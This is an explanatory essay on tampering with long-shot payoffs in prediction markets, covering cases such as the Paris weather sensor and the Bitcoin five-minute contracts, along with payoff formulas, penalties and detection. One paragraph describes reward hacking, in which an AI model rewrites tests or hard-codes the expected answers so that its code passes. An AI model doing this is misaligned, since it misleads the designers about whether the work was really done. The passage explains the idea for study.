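# Why unlikely, high-payoff outcomes attract manipulation, and whether reshaping payoffs helps

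## What counts as manipulating a payoff?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and pays $1 if a software company releases its new product by 30 June, and nothing otherwise. The company engineer who signs off the release buys 2,000 of these contracts for $100.

The honest probability of an outcome is the chance that it happens if nobody tampers with it. The team is badly behind schedule, so we assume the honest probability of a June release is 5%. A contract's fair price is its payoff multiplied by that probability, which comes to 5 cents, the price the engineer paid. Her stake, the money she has put at risk, is $100. The expected value of her position, meaning the average payout if the same bet could be repeated many times, is 5% of $2,000, or $100. Without tampering, the bet therefore earns her nothing on average.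 But she can approve an unfinished product for release on 29 June, and each percentage point she adds to the chance of a release raises her expected payout by $20. A long shot is an outcome like this one, with a low honest probability and a high payoff.

Nobody can look up an honest probability, so people usually use the market price instead. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, cites theoretical work in which the price is close to traders' average belief if the traders are well informed, averse to risk and limited in what they can bet. The price is a worse substitute when traders know that somebody can influence the event. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled a company whose staff bet on whether a project will meet its deadline and can also help or hinder it. The price in their model reflects everything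 the traders know plus the effect of everybody's interference. A price of 5 cents might therefore mean an honest probability of 5%, or an honest probability of 2% that expected interference raises to 5%. Even this interpretation depends on the model's assumption about attitudes to risk. In general, Ottaviani and Sørensen expect manipulation to bias the price as a guide to probability.

### Events, measurements and prices

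The engineer changes the event by signing off early, because the product then does go out by 30 June, whatever state it is in. Ottaviani and Sørensen's traders can similarly shift the odds of success, though each further shift takes more effort than the last. Traders work for success if they hold more contracts on success than on failure, and against it if they hold fewer. The two groups waste effort offsetting each other, but usually some net effect on the odds remains.

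Many people are in the engineer's position. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das list a congressional staffer who can sway a vote, a referee who can sway a match and a software engineer who can delay a release. They also point out that the power to affect an outcome is sometimes what gives a trader better information, so a market cannot simply do without such people.

Sometimes changing the event takes no effort. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Users of two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, had bet $84,000 on which words would be said during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). If Armstrong held no contracts, he made no money by settling other people's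 bets, but a speaker who held some could do the same thing for profit.

In the worst cases, people might cause harm to win a bet on it. The economist Robin Hanson calls this sabotage in his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). The closest case he could find was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber, who used options to bet $20,000 that the share price would fall, and in 2002 set off malicious code in a thousand company computers. The attack caused $3 million in damage, but the share price did not fall, and investigators soon caught him. In a later blog post, *Market Sabotage is Rare*, Hanson concludes that successful sabotage of firms for trading profit almost never happens. He expects a substantial risk in prediction markets only where an event is far easier to influence than the value of a company. Release dates and the words used on earnings calls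 easily meet that condition.

Someone can manipulate a payoff by changing the measurement that settles a bet, without changing the event being measured. Polymarket took bets on the highest temperature in Paris and settled them with readings from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April 2026, the sensor jumped to 22°C after an afternoon that had averaged 18°C, and one user won $14,000, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Nine days later it reached 22°C again, and a trader who had bet $119 on a temperature spike made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The trader had paid roughly half a cent per dollar of payoff. The French weather service filed a complaint with the airport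 police. In late April the police were still investigating and nobody had confirmed a cause. Weather enthusiasts guessed that someone had used a hairdryer or a lighter, which would have changed the sensor's reading without changing the temperature in Paris.

A vote can also determine the recorded outcome. Augur, a prediction market without a central operator, recorded outcomes by the consensus of participants called reporters, who could also bet on the same contracts. Chakraborty and Das built a small model of this arrangement with two players who each hold private information. The players trade one after the other, then both vote, and the average vote decides what the contracts pay. If the second player will probably stay out of the market and vote truthfully, the first player's trade still carries information about the likely result. If the second player will probably trade, the first sets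 a price that leaves enough profit for both, and they vote together for a result that has little connection to what either of them knew.

Price manipulation is trading to move a market's price without interfering with the event or its measurement. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham study a trader who wants the forecast probability of an event to be as high as possible and does not care whether she makes or loses money in the market. She benefits outside the market, for example if voters think her candidate is winning or a manager acts on an optimistic forecast. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* gives the example of a French national whose $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024 temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. The bet changed neither the votes nor the count. Someone who sincerely expected Trump to win would have moved the price just as far with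 the same money, so the trade alone is weak evidence of intent to manipulate.

From here on, "tampering" means changing an outcome, or its measurement, to collect a payoff without doing what the payoff is meant to reward. "Manipulation" on its own means the same thing. Price manipulation is a separate subject, discussed only for comparison.

Contracts that pay on a market price can blur the distinction between price manipulation and tampering with an outcome. For example, Polymarket sells a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader who holds it can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the contract's launch, net order flow on the large exchange Binance jumped by about 50% in the final ten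 seconds. The price then partly fell back within ten seconds, which it should not do if the late orders had reflected real news. Buying Bitcoin to trigger the payoff counts as tampering because it changes the price that determines the outcome, even though it looks like price manipulation because the trader acts only by trading.

### Effort, gambling and luck

Large payoffs also encourage hard work. Suppose that instead of approving the product before it is ready, the engineer works every weekend to finish it, and it ships on time and in good order. If the company had promised her a $2,000 bonus for a June release, she has earned it. But suppose she did the work to profit from her prediction market contracts. The market is meant to pay people for forecasting, and she changed the odds after buying the contracts at 5 cents, at the expense of whoever sold them to her. Ottaviani and Sørensen count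 this as outcome manipulation, even though the company is presumably pleased. The same work can therefore be honest effort under one payoff and tampering under another, depending on each payoff's purpose, which people do not always write down.

Honest risk-taking doesn't count as manipulation. A fund manager who gets a bonus only if her fund returns at least 20% in a year can swap a stable portfolio for a volatile one, which raises her chance of both a huge gain and a huge loss. Investors may hate this, and the bonus may be badly designed, but the returns are real and accurately recorded. She has chosen one of the gambles her job allows, whereas a manager who invents returns has falsified the record.

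These are hard to tell apart from the result alone. In October 2026 Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly picked Katie Zacharia as the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). Such a win could come from luck, a shrewd reading of politics, an inside tip, or influence over the appointment. Only the last would be tampering. Trading on a tip may be unfair or illegal, but it changes neither the event nor the measurement.

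Some rough arithmetic gives an idea of how far a win can go as evidence. Suppose that one bettor in a hundred tampers and always succeeds, while the rest rely on luck. With an honest probability of 5%, about one winner in six is a tamperer. With an honest probability of 0.5%, near the price of the Paris temperature bet, it is two in three. Longer odds make a win more suspicious, and yet a third of those winners did nothing at all. (The figures assume that tampering is equally common at both odds, which need not be true.)

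Investigators therefore look for other evidence. In the Paris case, NPR reported, the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the spike and that the winning bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. Dai and colleagues had a public blockchain record of every trade, but they still identified manipulators by who profited, since nobody can observe intent directly. They also had to consider the innocent explanation that a dealer who had sold the contract might buy Bitcoin to offset her risk. They reject it partly because such a dealer would build up her position gradually, while the orders came in one burst at the end. They also found suspicious orders when the contract was nearly decided and a dealer would have had almost nothing to offset. These are good reasons to suspect manipulation in the overall pattern, but they don't prove that any single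 trader was guilty.

Ordinary share trading has the same difficulty. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, describe an earlier result by the economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale, who showed that a manipulator can profit just by buying and then selling, because other traders cannot tell whether a large buyer knows something good about the firm or wants them to think so. Aggarwal and Wu's own data are 142 manipulation cases from the US securities regulator's litigation releases between 1990 and 2001. They acknowledge that this sample misses any manipulator the regulator did not notice or pursue.

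### Markets, contests and trained models

Manipulation of a payoff is easiest to see in markets that pay out depending on an event, because the payoff, the price and the stake are all sums of money. These markets include prediction markets and many derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Dai and colleagues cite figures showing that combined monthly volume on two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, grew from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. Every contract that pays on an event needs a rule for deciding what happened, so a manipulator can interfere with either the event or its measurement.

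Contests and pay plans often reward exceptional results and pay little or nothing for ordinary ones. A sales prize, for example, goes to the top seller. A stock option, the right to buy shares later at a price set in advance, is worth exercising only if the shares end up above that price. People may risk their time or their job, and usually don't buy a 5-cent contract as they might in a market. Effort also matters more than in a market because prizes are normally meant to encourage it, which makes honest responses harder to distinguish from dishonest ones.

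In reinforcement learning, a program has an AI model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model towards the behaviour that scored well. The score is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want. Designers who want working software, for example, may score the model on whether its code passes a set of tests. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted. A model could do this by rewriting the tests, or by producing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The second method leaves the tests intact, just as raising a thermometer's reading with a hairdryer leaves the thermometer in working order. Nobody in this setting holds a stake, and the model need not intend anything, because the adjustment makes cheating more likely whenever an attempt that cheats scores well.

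### Rare payoffs and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the extreme values lie. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Two examples show how much this matters:

- Light tail (exponential, average 1): a value above 10 turns up once in about 22,000 draws, and a value above 20 once in about 485 million.
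- Heavy tail (the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*², for *x* of 1 or more): a value above 10 turns up once in 100 draws, and a value above 20 once in 400.

A rare, large payoff need not have a heavy tail. The engineer's 2,000 contracts pay either nothing or $2,000, so the chance of more than $2,000 is zero, which is as light as a tail can get. The tail is just as light for the Paris bet, although it returned about 180 times the stake, and for a model that scores 1 when its code passes the tests and 0 when it fails, however rarely it passes. Heavy tails require that far larger payoffs be possible. They can arise when a payoff has no ceiling, as with the profits of a new company, or when a proxy reward can rise far above anything its designers had in mind.

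## When does tampering with an unlikely outcome pay most?

The engineer who held 2,000 contracts on a June release gained $20 in expected payout for each percentage point she added to its chances. She could buy that many for $100 because they cost 5 cents each. At 50 cents, the same $100 would have bought 200 contracts, and each percentage point would have added $2.

The general version is short. Let *p* be the honest probability of an outcome, and suppose that a contract paying $1 if it happens sells at the fair price of *p* dollars. A stake of *S* dollars buys *S*/*p* contracts. Without tampering they pay out *S*/*p* × *p* = *S* on average, so the bet breaks even. If tampering raises the probability from *p* to *p* + *d*, the average payout becomes *S*/*p* × (*p* + *d*), and the gain from tampering is

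*Sd*/*p*.

Halving the honest probability therefore doubles the gain. With a stake of $1,000 and a rise of one percentage point, the gain is $20 at an honest probability of 0.5, $100 at 0.1, $1,000 at 0.01 and $10,000 at 0.001. This is the simple argument for expecting manipulators to prefer long shots. The algebra is correct, but it relies on three assumptions that are doubtful for long shots: the stake stays fixed as the honest probability falls, the rise in probability also stays fixed, and the tamperer can buy every contract at the honest price.

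It also assumes that the tamperer cares only about her average profit. If the honest probability is 0.1%, adding one percentage point raises her chance of winning to 1.1%, so she still loses her $1,000 about 99 times in 100. She would need 63 attempts, and $63,000 in stakes, for an even chance of winning at least once. In his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's book, Hanson points out the same difficulty with sabotaging companies. Share prices move for many reasons, so a saboteur would need a long series of attacks to be reasonably confident of a profit, and someone in a position to carry out one attack can rarely carry out a series.

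A tamperer's winnings come from other traders, who may suspect manipulation. Dai and colleagues find that manipulation of Bitcoin contracts lowers what an ordinary trader can expect to collect, even one who favours neither side. Sellers who suspect this will charge more. Suppose they see a 10% chance that somebody will raise the outcome's probability by a percentage point, so they add a tenth of a cent to the price. If the contract would be worth 50 cents without tampering, the tamperer's gain on a $1,000 stake falls from $20 to about $18. If it would be worth a tenth of a cent, the price doubles and the gain falls from $10,000 to $4,500. A little suspicion therefore protects long shots much better than even bets, although long shots are still by far the better target.

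### A fixed stake or a fixed number of contracts

In *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, Nechepurenko (2026) writes the gain from influencing an event as the number of contracts multiplied by the rise in probability. For *N* contracts and a rise of *d*, the gain is *Nd*, which doesn't depend on the honest probability. Long shots looked attractive above only because a fixed stake buys more contracts when each one is cheap.

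If the tamperer is limited by her savings, her stake is fixed and *Sd*/*p* applies. Often the limit is something else. An exchange may cap the number of contracts one person can hold. Sellers may be scarce, because at a tenth of a cent, $1,000 buys a million contracts, and somebody has to risk $999,000 to collect that $1,000. Or the payoff may come from an employer. A $2,000 bonus for a June release works like 2,000 free contracts, so raising the probability of a June release by one percentage point is worth $20 to the engineer, whether the probability without tampering is 50% or 5%.

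People who could tamper with an outcome may also have something to lose if they succeed. Hanson imagines an employee who stands to gain at least $200 in professional reputation if a project finishes on time. He would let that employee pay $50 for a contract that pays $100 if the project is late, since the employee would still be at least $100 better off if it finished on time than if it didn't. This works because the contract costs half of what it pays. At one cent on the dollar, the same $50 would buy a contract that pays $5,000 if the project is late, and the prospect of losing $200 in reputation would do little to deter the employee from delaying it.

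Nechepurenko studies leverage, which he defines as the number of $1 contracts a trader holds divided by the capital she puts up. Traders usually get leverage by borrowing, but by this definition someone who pays in full for 5-cent contracts has leverage of 20, because each dollar controls $20 of payoff. His main result therefore also applies to long shots. If the cost of tampering doesn't depend on the size of the bet, tampering pays only above a certain leverage, equal to the total cost divided by the product of the capital and the rise in probability. For fully paid contracts, it pays only when the honest probability is below *Sd* (the stake times the rise in probability) divided by the cost. A $500 bribe that adds one percentage point is worth paying on a $1,000 stake only if the honest probability is below 2%.

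Nechepurenko says assuming a fixed cost might be reasonable for a bribe over a limited range of bet sizes. He expects the assumption to fail if the effort has to grow with the size of the event, if a bigger position is easier to detect, or if the market price already reflects the influence.

### How far can tampering move the probability?

The $10,000 figure depends on the assumption that raising a probability from 0.1% to 1.1% takes the same effort as raising it from 50% to 51%. That seems odd, because the first change makes the outcome eleven times as likely and the second makes it only slightly more likely.

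Another assumption is that a given effort multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The odds of an outcome are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Adding a small amount *m* to the log-odds raises the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*)*m*, which is largest when *p* is one half and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. With *m* = 0.04, which multiplies the odds by about 1.04, the probability rises by about one percentage point at 0.5, a third of a point at 0.1, and 0.004 of a point at 0.001.

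With a fixed stake, the gain is now about *S*(1 − *p*)*m*. As the outcome becomes less likely, the stake buys more contracts, but tampering raises the probability by less. These effects nearly cancel out once the honest probability is below 10%, so the gain hardly changes. With a fixed number of contracts, the gain is about *Np*(1 − *p*)*m*, which is largest for an even bet.

At the other extreme, the tamperer may be able to force the outcome. Her gain is then *S*(1/*p* − 1) with a fixed stake and *N*(1 − *p*) with a fixed number of contracts. The table compares all six cases for a stake of $1,000 or a holding of 2,000 contracts, which are equal at a price of 50 cents.

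| What tampering does | What is fixed | Gain | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one percentage point | Stake | *Sd*/*p* | $20 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Adds one percentage point | Contracts | *Nd* | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Adds 0.04 to the log-odds | Stake | *S*(1 − *p*)*m* | $20 | $36 | $40 | $40 |
| Adds 0.04 to the log-odds | Contracts | *Np*(1 − *p*)*m* | $20 | $7.20 | $0.79 | $0.08 |
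| Forces the outcome | Stake | *S*(1/*p* − 1) | $1,000 | $9,000 | $99,000 | $999,000 |
| Forces the outcome | Contracts | *N*(1 − *p*) | $1,000 | $1,800 | $1,980 | $1,998 |

Which row applies depends mostly on how much control the tamperer has. Log-odds seem reasonable for someone who is one influence among many, such as a single player on a football team or one programmer on a large project. If the team is losing badly, a little extra help will not save it. The engineer who signs off the release can nearly force the outcome, as can anyone alone with a thermometer. For them, the honest probability doesn't indicate how hard tampering is, because the things that make the outcome unlikely (a project behind schedule, a cool evening) don't make it harder to tamper.

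### When buying raises the price

In all six rows, the price is assumed to stay fixed while the tamperer buys. This assumption is least believable where the table shows the largest gains. In some prediction markets, an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, sells the contracts and raises the price as people buy. In *Designing Markets for Prediction*, Chen and Pennock (2010) describe one pricing formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, as the standard choice and list Yahoo! and Microsoft among its users.

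*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market in which each trader replaces the current probability with her own. Once the result is known, she receives *b* times the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, minus *b* times the logarithm of the probability it had before her trade. The number *b* is the market's liquidity, and when it is larger, each purchase moves the price less and the operator can lose more.

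A trader who moves the probability from *p* to 1 and then forces the outcome makes a profit of *b* ln 1 − *b* ln *p*, which equals *b* ln(1/*p*). With *b* = $1,000, that comes to $693 at an honest probability of 0.5, $2,303 at 0.1, $4,605 at 0.01 and $6,908 at 0.001. Each tenfold fall in the honest probability adds another $2,303, whereas with a fixed stake and a price that doesn't react to her buying, it multiplies the profit by about ten. The price can't reach $1, since that would take infinitely many contracts, but stopping at 99 cents reduces her profit by only about $10. If she buys from one cent up to 99 cents, she gets 9,190 contracts for $4,595, an average of 50 cents each, because her own buying raises the price.

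If she can add only one percentage point, she has very little to gain. She stops buying when the price reaches the new probability, and her expected profit is 20 cents at an honest probability of 0.5, $3.91 at 0.01 and $16.43 at 0.001. Long shots are still the better target, but even their profit is too small to justify risking a job.

The operator pays for the tamperer's gains. Chen and Pennock point out that the market maker loses the most when traders push the actual outcome's probability to 1, and a trader who forces an outcome does this. If the market starts with equal probabilities on every outcome, the worst loss is *b* times the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Replacing a yes-or-no question with one that has a thousand equally likely answers therefore raises a tamperer's maximum gain from $693 to $6,908.

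A trader who can bring about either of two results will tend to choose the more surprising one. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, analyze this in a game with two traders who also vote on the result, where a contract can pay nothing, 50 cents or $1. Suppose the first player has pushed the price from 50 cents to 90 cents and will vote yes. With *b* = $1,000, the second player can make $105 by voting yes and pushing the price to $1, or $511 by voting no, which fixes the payout at 50 cents, and pushing the price down to match. If the first player had stopped at 70 cents, voting yes would have earned her $357 and voting no only $87. Voting no becomes more profitable for her once the first player pushes the price above 80 cents under the logarithmic rule, or 75 cents under a quadratic one. The simple claim about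 unlikely outcomes works well here because neither vote costs her anything and she can pick whichever the price makes more profitable.

One remedy is to reward each participant more for the outcome the organiser wants than they could make by working against it. Chen and Pennock describe a version of this from Shi, Conitzer and Guo's *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009). It is expensive because the organiser has to do this for every participant separately. With *n* participants, the total payment in the worst case is on the order of *n* times the usual one. The less likely the bad outcome, the more somebody could make by forcing it, so the larger each reward has to be.

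### Outcomes decided by a threshold

Many contracts pay if a measured quantity passes a threshold, such as a temperature above 21°C or sales above a target. Tampering is pivotal if it changes which side of the threshold the result falls on. Raising the quantity by a small amount *u* is pivotal only if the honest result would have fallen short by less than *u*. The chance of this is about *f* × *u*, where *f* is the honest result's probability density (probability per unit of the quantity) at the threshold.

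So the rise in probability *d* is *fu*, and the honest probability *p* is the chance of passing the threshold without help. The gain per dollar staked, *d*/*p*, is therefore *u* times *f*/*p*. Statisticians call *f*/*p* the hazard rate. Engineers use it for the rate at which machines that have reached a given age break down. For a tamperer, it measures how common near misses are compared with honest successes.

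The hazard rate behaves very differently across distributions. The next table shows the gain on a $1,000 stake from a push of 0.01 units. The normal distribution is the bell curve, and the exponential and Pareto distributions are the earlier examples of a light and a heavy tail. Units differ between columns, so only comparisons down a column are meaningful.

| Honest probability of passing | Normal (standard deviation 1) | Exponential (average 1) | Pareto (tail 1/*x*²) |
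|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $8 | $10 | $14 |
| 0.1 | $18 | $10 | $6 |
| 0.01 | $27 | $10 | $2 |
| 0.001 | $34 | $10 | $0.63 |

With a normal distribution, most results that pass an extreme threshold pass it narrowly, and many others fall just short, so a small push helps more as the threshold rises. With the Pareto distribution, results that pass tend to pass by a wide margin. Those above 10 average 20, and those above 31.6 average about 63. Near misses are relatively scarce, so a small push helps less as the threshold rises. With the exponential distribution, a small push helps equally at every threshold. Even the normal case only weakly supports the simple claim, since making the outcome 500 times less likely raises the gain only about fourfold.

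The gain also depends on how the push scales with the threshold. A sales manager may find a 1% overstatement about as easy at $10 million as at $1 million. If the push is a fixed percentage of the threshold, the gain in the Pareto case is about $20 per $1,000 staked at every threshold, while in the exponential case it rises as the outcome becomes less likely.

The gain from a large push has to be calculated by comparing the probabilities with and without it, rather than from the hazard rate. Suppose that daily highs are normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 2°C, and that somebody can warm the sensor by 4°C. A contract on a high at least 4°C above the forecast has a 2.3% chance of paying out without tampering and a 50% chance with it, an average gain of about $21 per dollar staked. For a contract on at least 6°C above the forecast, the chance rises from 0.13%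 to 16%, and the average gain is about $117 per dollar. The more extreme bet is much better on average, although it still loses about five times out of six.

A heavy tail in the measured quantity is different from a heavy tail in the payoff. A $1 contract on a company's sales never pays more than $1, however wildly sales vary. Heavy-tailed sales make a small fixed push less useful at high thresholds, as in the Pareto column. The payoff is heavy-tailed only if it keeps growing with the result, as an uncapped commission on sales does. Rare results then account for much of the money. If a commission follows the Pareto distribution above, the 1% of results above 10 contribute 10% of the average payout. If it follows the exponential distribution, results above 10 contribute about 0.05%. An uncapped commission has no threshold at which a small push could decide the payout, and somebody who can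 invent a sale would want to invent an enormous one, unless enormous sales are harder to fake.

### Ottaviani and Sørensen's model

Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of staff who bet on their own project is the clearest theoretical challenge to the simple claim. The staff start with different beliefs, and each receives some private information. Each then chooses how many contracts to hold and how much to tamper. Tampering raises or lowers the log-odds of success by an amount *m* and costs *c*(*m*), which rises more and more steeply as the shift grows in either direction.

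The traders are also averse to risk. A coefficient *A* measures how much they dislike it, and it doesn't depend on how rich they are. A trader buys contracts until one more would add as much expected disutility if the project fails as expected utility if it succeeds. She tampers until the cost of a little more equals what it adds to her expected utility. Putting the two conditions together gives a simple rule:

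marginal cost of tampering = (her belief − the price) / *A*.

She works for the project's success if she thinks it is more likely than the market price implies, and against it if she thinks it is less likely. When success is unlikely, her estimate of its probability and the price are both small, so the difference between them is small too.

Suppose an optimist believes the odds of success are three times the market odds, a pessimist believes they are a third of the market odds, and *A* is 0.001 per dollar for both. The table gives the most each would spend for one more unit of log-odds, and shows how quickly the incentive fades.

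| Price | Optimist's belief | Optimist would spend | Pessimist's belief | Pessimist would spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | $250 | 0.25 | $250 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | $150 | 0.036 | $64 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | $19 | 0.0034 | $6.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.0030 | $2.00 | 0.0003 | $0.67 |

In this model, the optimist tampers least with the longest shot. One reason is that her holding depends on her disagreement with the market and her aversion to risk, not on the price. She holds about 1,100 contracts at every price, so her stake falls from $549 at 50 cents to $1.10 at a tenth of a cent. Her tampering also shifts the log-odds, which barely changes a probability close to zero. This is the case in the fourth row of the first table, where gains are highest for an even bet. Finally, the price already reflects everybody's tampering, so she can't buy at the price that would hold without it from a seller who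 doesn't expect it.

The effects of the optimist's and the pessimist's tampering cancel out only when the price is 50 cents. The two traders hold equally large positions and face the same costs, but when the project is unlikely to succeed, the optimist's belief is closer to one half. The same shift in log-odds therefore changes the probability more by her estimate than by the pessimist's, so she has more reason to tamper. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that with two equally risk-averse traders, tampering on net favours success when the price is below one half and failure when it is above.

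This partly supports the simple claim, because in any one market net tampering pushes towards the less likely of the two results. But the push does not necessarily grow as that result becomes less likely. In the example, if the marginal cost rises in proportion to the amount of tampering, the net push is greatest at a price of about 20 cents and close to zero at a tenth of a cent. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that the push is never strong enough to turn an unlikely success into the favourite.

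I don't read this as refuting the simple claim, because Ottaviani and Sørensen's model assumes a different kind of tamperer. Nobody in it can easily force the outcome, and nobody puts a fixed sum on whatever contract offers the longest odds. The model fits a company's staff nudging a shared project better than it fits a stranger with a hairdryer. Ottaviani and Sørensen also call their formula for tampering one of many possible ones, and they admit it may be unrealistic to assume that traders take the price as given even though they know they can influence the event.

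### Getting caught

Suppose a tamperer bets $1,000, can raise the outcome's probability by one percentage point, and has a 10% chance of being caught. A fixed fine of $5,000 costs her $500 on average, whichever outcome she bets on. That is enough to cancel her gain from tampering with likelier outcomes, but it only slightly reduces her gain from remote ones.

A penalty can instead be proportional to the gain. If she has to pay three times her expected gain when caught, she loses 30% of that gain on average at every honest probability, and long shots keep their full advantage. Tampering loses money on average only if the multiple times the chance of detection exceeds one, which here requires a multiple above ten. Long shots would then lose the most.

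However, courts can observe only a person's actual winnings, not her expected gain. In the last column below, she pays three times what she won, but only if she wins and gets caught.

| Honest probability | Gain with no penalty | After a $5,000 fine | After a penalty of three times the expected gain | After a penalty of three times the winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20 | −$480 | $14 | −$133 |
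| 0.1 | $100 | −$400 | $70 | −$197 |
| 0.01 | $1,000 | $500 | $700 | $406 |
| 0.001 | $10,000 | $9,500 | $7,000 | $6,703 |

The penalty on winnings works well at deterring tampering with an even bet, because most of the tamperer's wins would have happened anyway and she pays the penalty on those too. With the longest shot, tampering causes nearly every win, and the penalty takes only about a third of her gain. Both the fixed fine and the penalty on winnings therefore steer her towards unlikely outcomes, unless they are large enough to stop her altogether.

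The chance of detection is unlikely to be 10% for every bet. Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Wealth or Stealth?*, model an insider who knows whether an asset will be worth $1 or nothing. The chance of a successful prosecution rises with the size of the trade but stays below 100%. The insider faces civil penalties based on profit and criminal penalties that depend mainly on the trading itself. Anyone who has tampered with a long shot has the same need to hide a large position, although insider trading itself isn't tampering.

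Suppose the chance of being caught is 2% for 2,000 contracts, 10% for 10,000, 63% for 100,000 and nearly 100% for a million. With the same $5,000 fine, the tamperer now loses about $2,200 on average at an honest probability of 0.01. At 0.001 she still makes $5,000, because her $10,000 gain exceeds the fine she is almost certain to pay. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (2026) finds a similar result for insiders. Where criminal penalties do little to punish large trades, the insider still wants to make arbitrarily large ones. Concentrating the penalties rather than averaging them over the trading period mainly affects how fast the insider's position grows as the announcement approaches.

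Buying a million contracts at a tenth of a cent would stand out by number of contracts but not by dollars spent, since the trade costs only $1,000. Ma and colleagues argue that insiders hide among large numbers of ordinary traders, and a contract that almost nobody expects to pay probably attracts few such traders. A win at very long odds is also suspicious in itself. For these reasons, a careful tamperer might avoid the longest shots even if the law treated every outcome alike. In *Market Sabotage is Rare*, Hanson finds that successful saboteurs are mostly people who trade with their own money, do the damage themselves and feel fairly safe from detection. His first recommendation is to ensure investigators can subpoena trading records.

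If the expected penalty grows faster than the size of the position, the best target can be a moderately unlikely outcome. Nechepurenko proves that enlarging a position stops being profitable once each extra contract adds more in expected penalties and trading costs than in expected payout. Suppose the expected penalty grows with the square of the number of contracts held, from $5 for 10,000 contracts to $500 for 100,000 and $50,000 for a million. On a $1,000 stake, tampering then earns about $95 at an honest probability of 0.1 and $500 at 0.01, but loses $40,000 at 0.001. A tamperer who had to spend the whole $1,000 on one of these outcomes would choose the one with a 1% chance.

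## Do traders tamper most with long shots?

The formulas in the last section imply different best bets for a tamperer. Testing them requires examples of one kind of tampering at many different prices. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts come close to providing this, because a new one opens every five minutes, day and night, and anyone can try to influence the result by trading Bitcoin.

### A bet that settles every five minutes

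A contract on a rise pays if Bitcoin ends the five-minute window no lower than it started. Suppose Bitcoin started at $100,000 and is at $99,980 with ten seconds left. Someone who holds contracts on a rise needs to lift the price by $20, or 0.02%, for a few seconds. She buys a lot of Bitcoin, the price reaches $100,000, and her contracts pay. She can then sell the Bitcoin, probably at a small loss.

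During the months covered here, the contract settled on a single price reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Heavy trading on one exchange can still move that reading, because traders quickly close price gaps between exchanges. The final price on Binance, the largest exchange, and the official result were on the same side of the starting price about 85% of the time.

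Trading in the contract began on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues treat the launch as a natural experiment (a change they did not control), comparing the next 56 days with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any of these short Bitcoin contracts. In the earlier period, the last ten seconds of each five-minute interval looked much like the rest of it. After the launch, net order flow (the gap between purchases and sales, in either direction) jumped 50% in those ten seconds, whereas fifteen-minute contracts had produced a rise of only about 7%. Bitcoin trading may have changed in other ways between 2025 and 2026, but few other changes would show up only in the last ten seconds of each interval.

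In a typical five-minute window, Polymarket users trade about 105,000 contracts, while Binance handles $3.15 million of Bitcoin. A short burst of Bitcoin orders at the end can still be enough to change the outcome, because in half of all windows the price ends within 0.066% of where it started.

### Even bets or long shots?

In about 6% of windows, a contract that pays if Bitcoin rises cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. The final jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in these nearly even windows as in the others. This makes sense for a contract with a threshold, since a push of a given size is most likely to change the outcome when Bitcoin is already close to its starting price. The pattern also counts against the simple claim that manipulators prefer long shots.

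To find out whether the pushes work, Dai and colleagues score each window by dividing its net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second flow earlier in the window. They classify the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 windows, as manipulated. The final flow in each of these was at least 16 times the typical flow, and it averaged $1.7 million. The score doesn't depend on the contract's price or on who won. A third of the nearly even windows were classified as manipulated, compared with 9% of the others. Weekends account for 44% of the manipulated windows and 27% of the rest, probably because fewer people trade then, so the same money moves the price further.

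The results were very different when one side seemed almost certain to win. A side priced at 90 cents or more normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when there was a push against it. The table gives the underdog's chances at each price. The last two columns are calculated from those chances and are not observed profits. They assume the tamperer bought the underdog at a price equal to its normal win rate.

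| Favourite's price | Underdog normally wins | Underdog wins with a push | Gain on a $1,000 stake | Gain on 2,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
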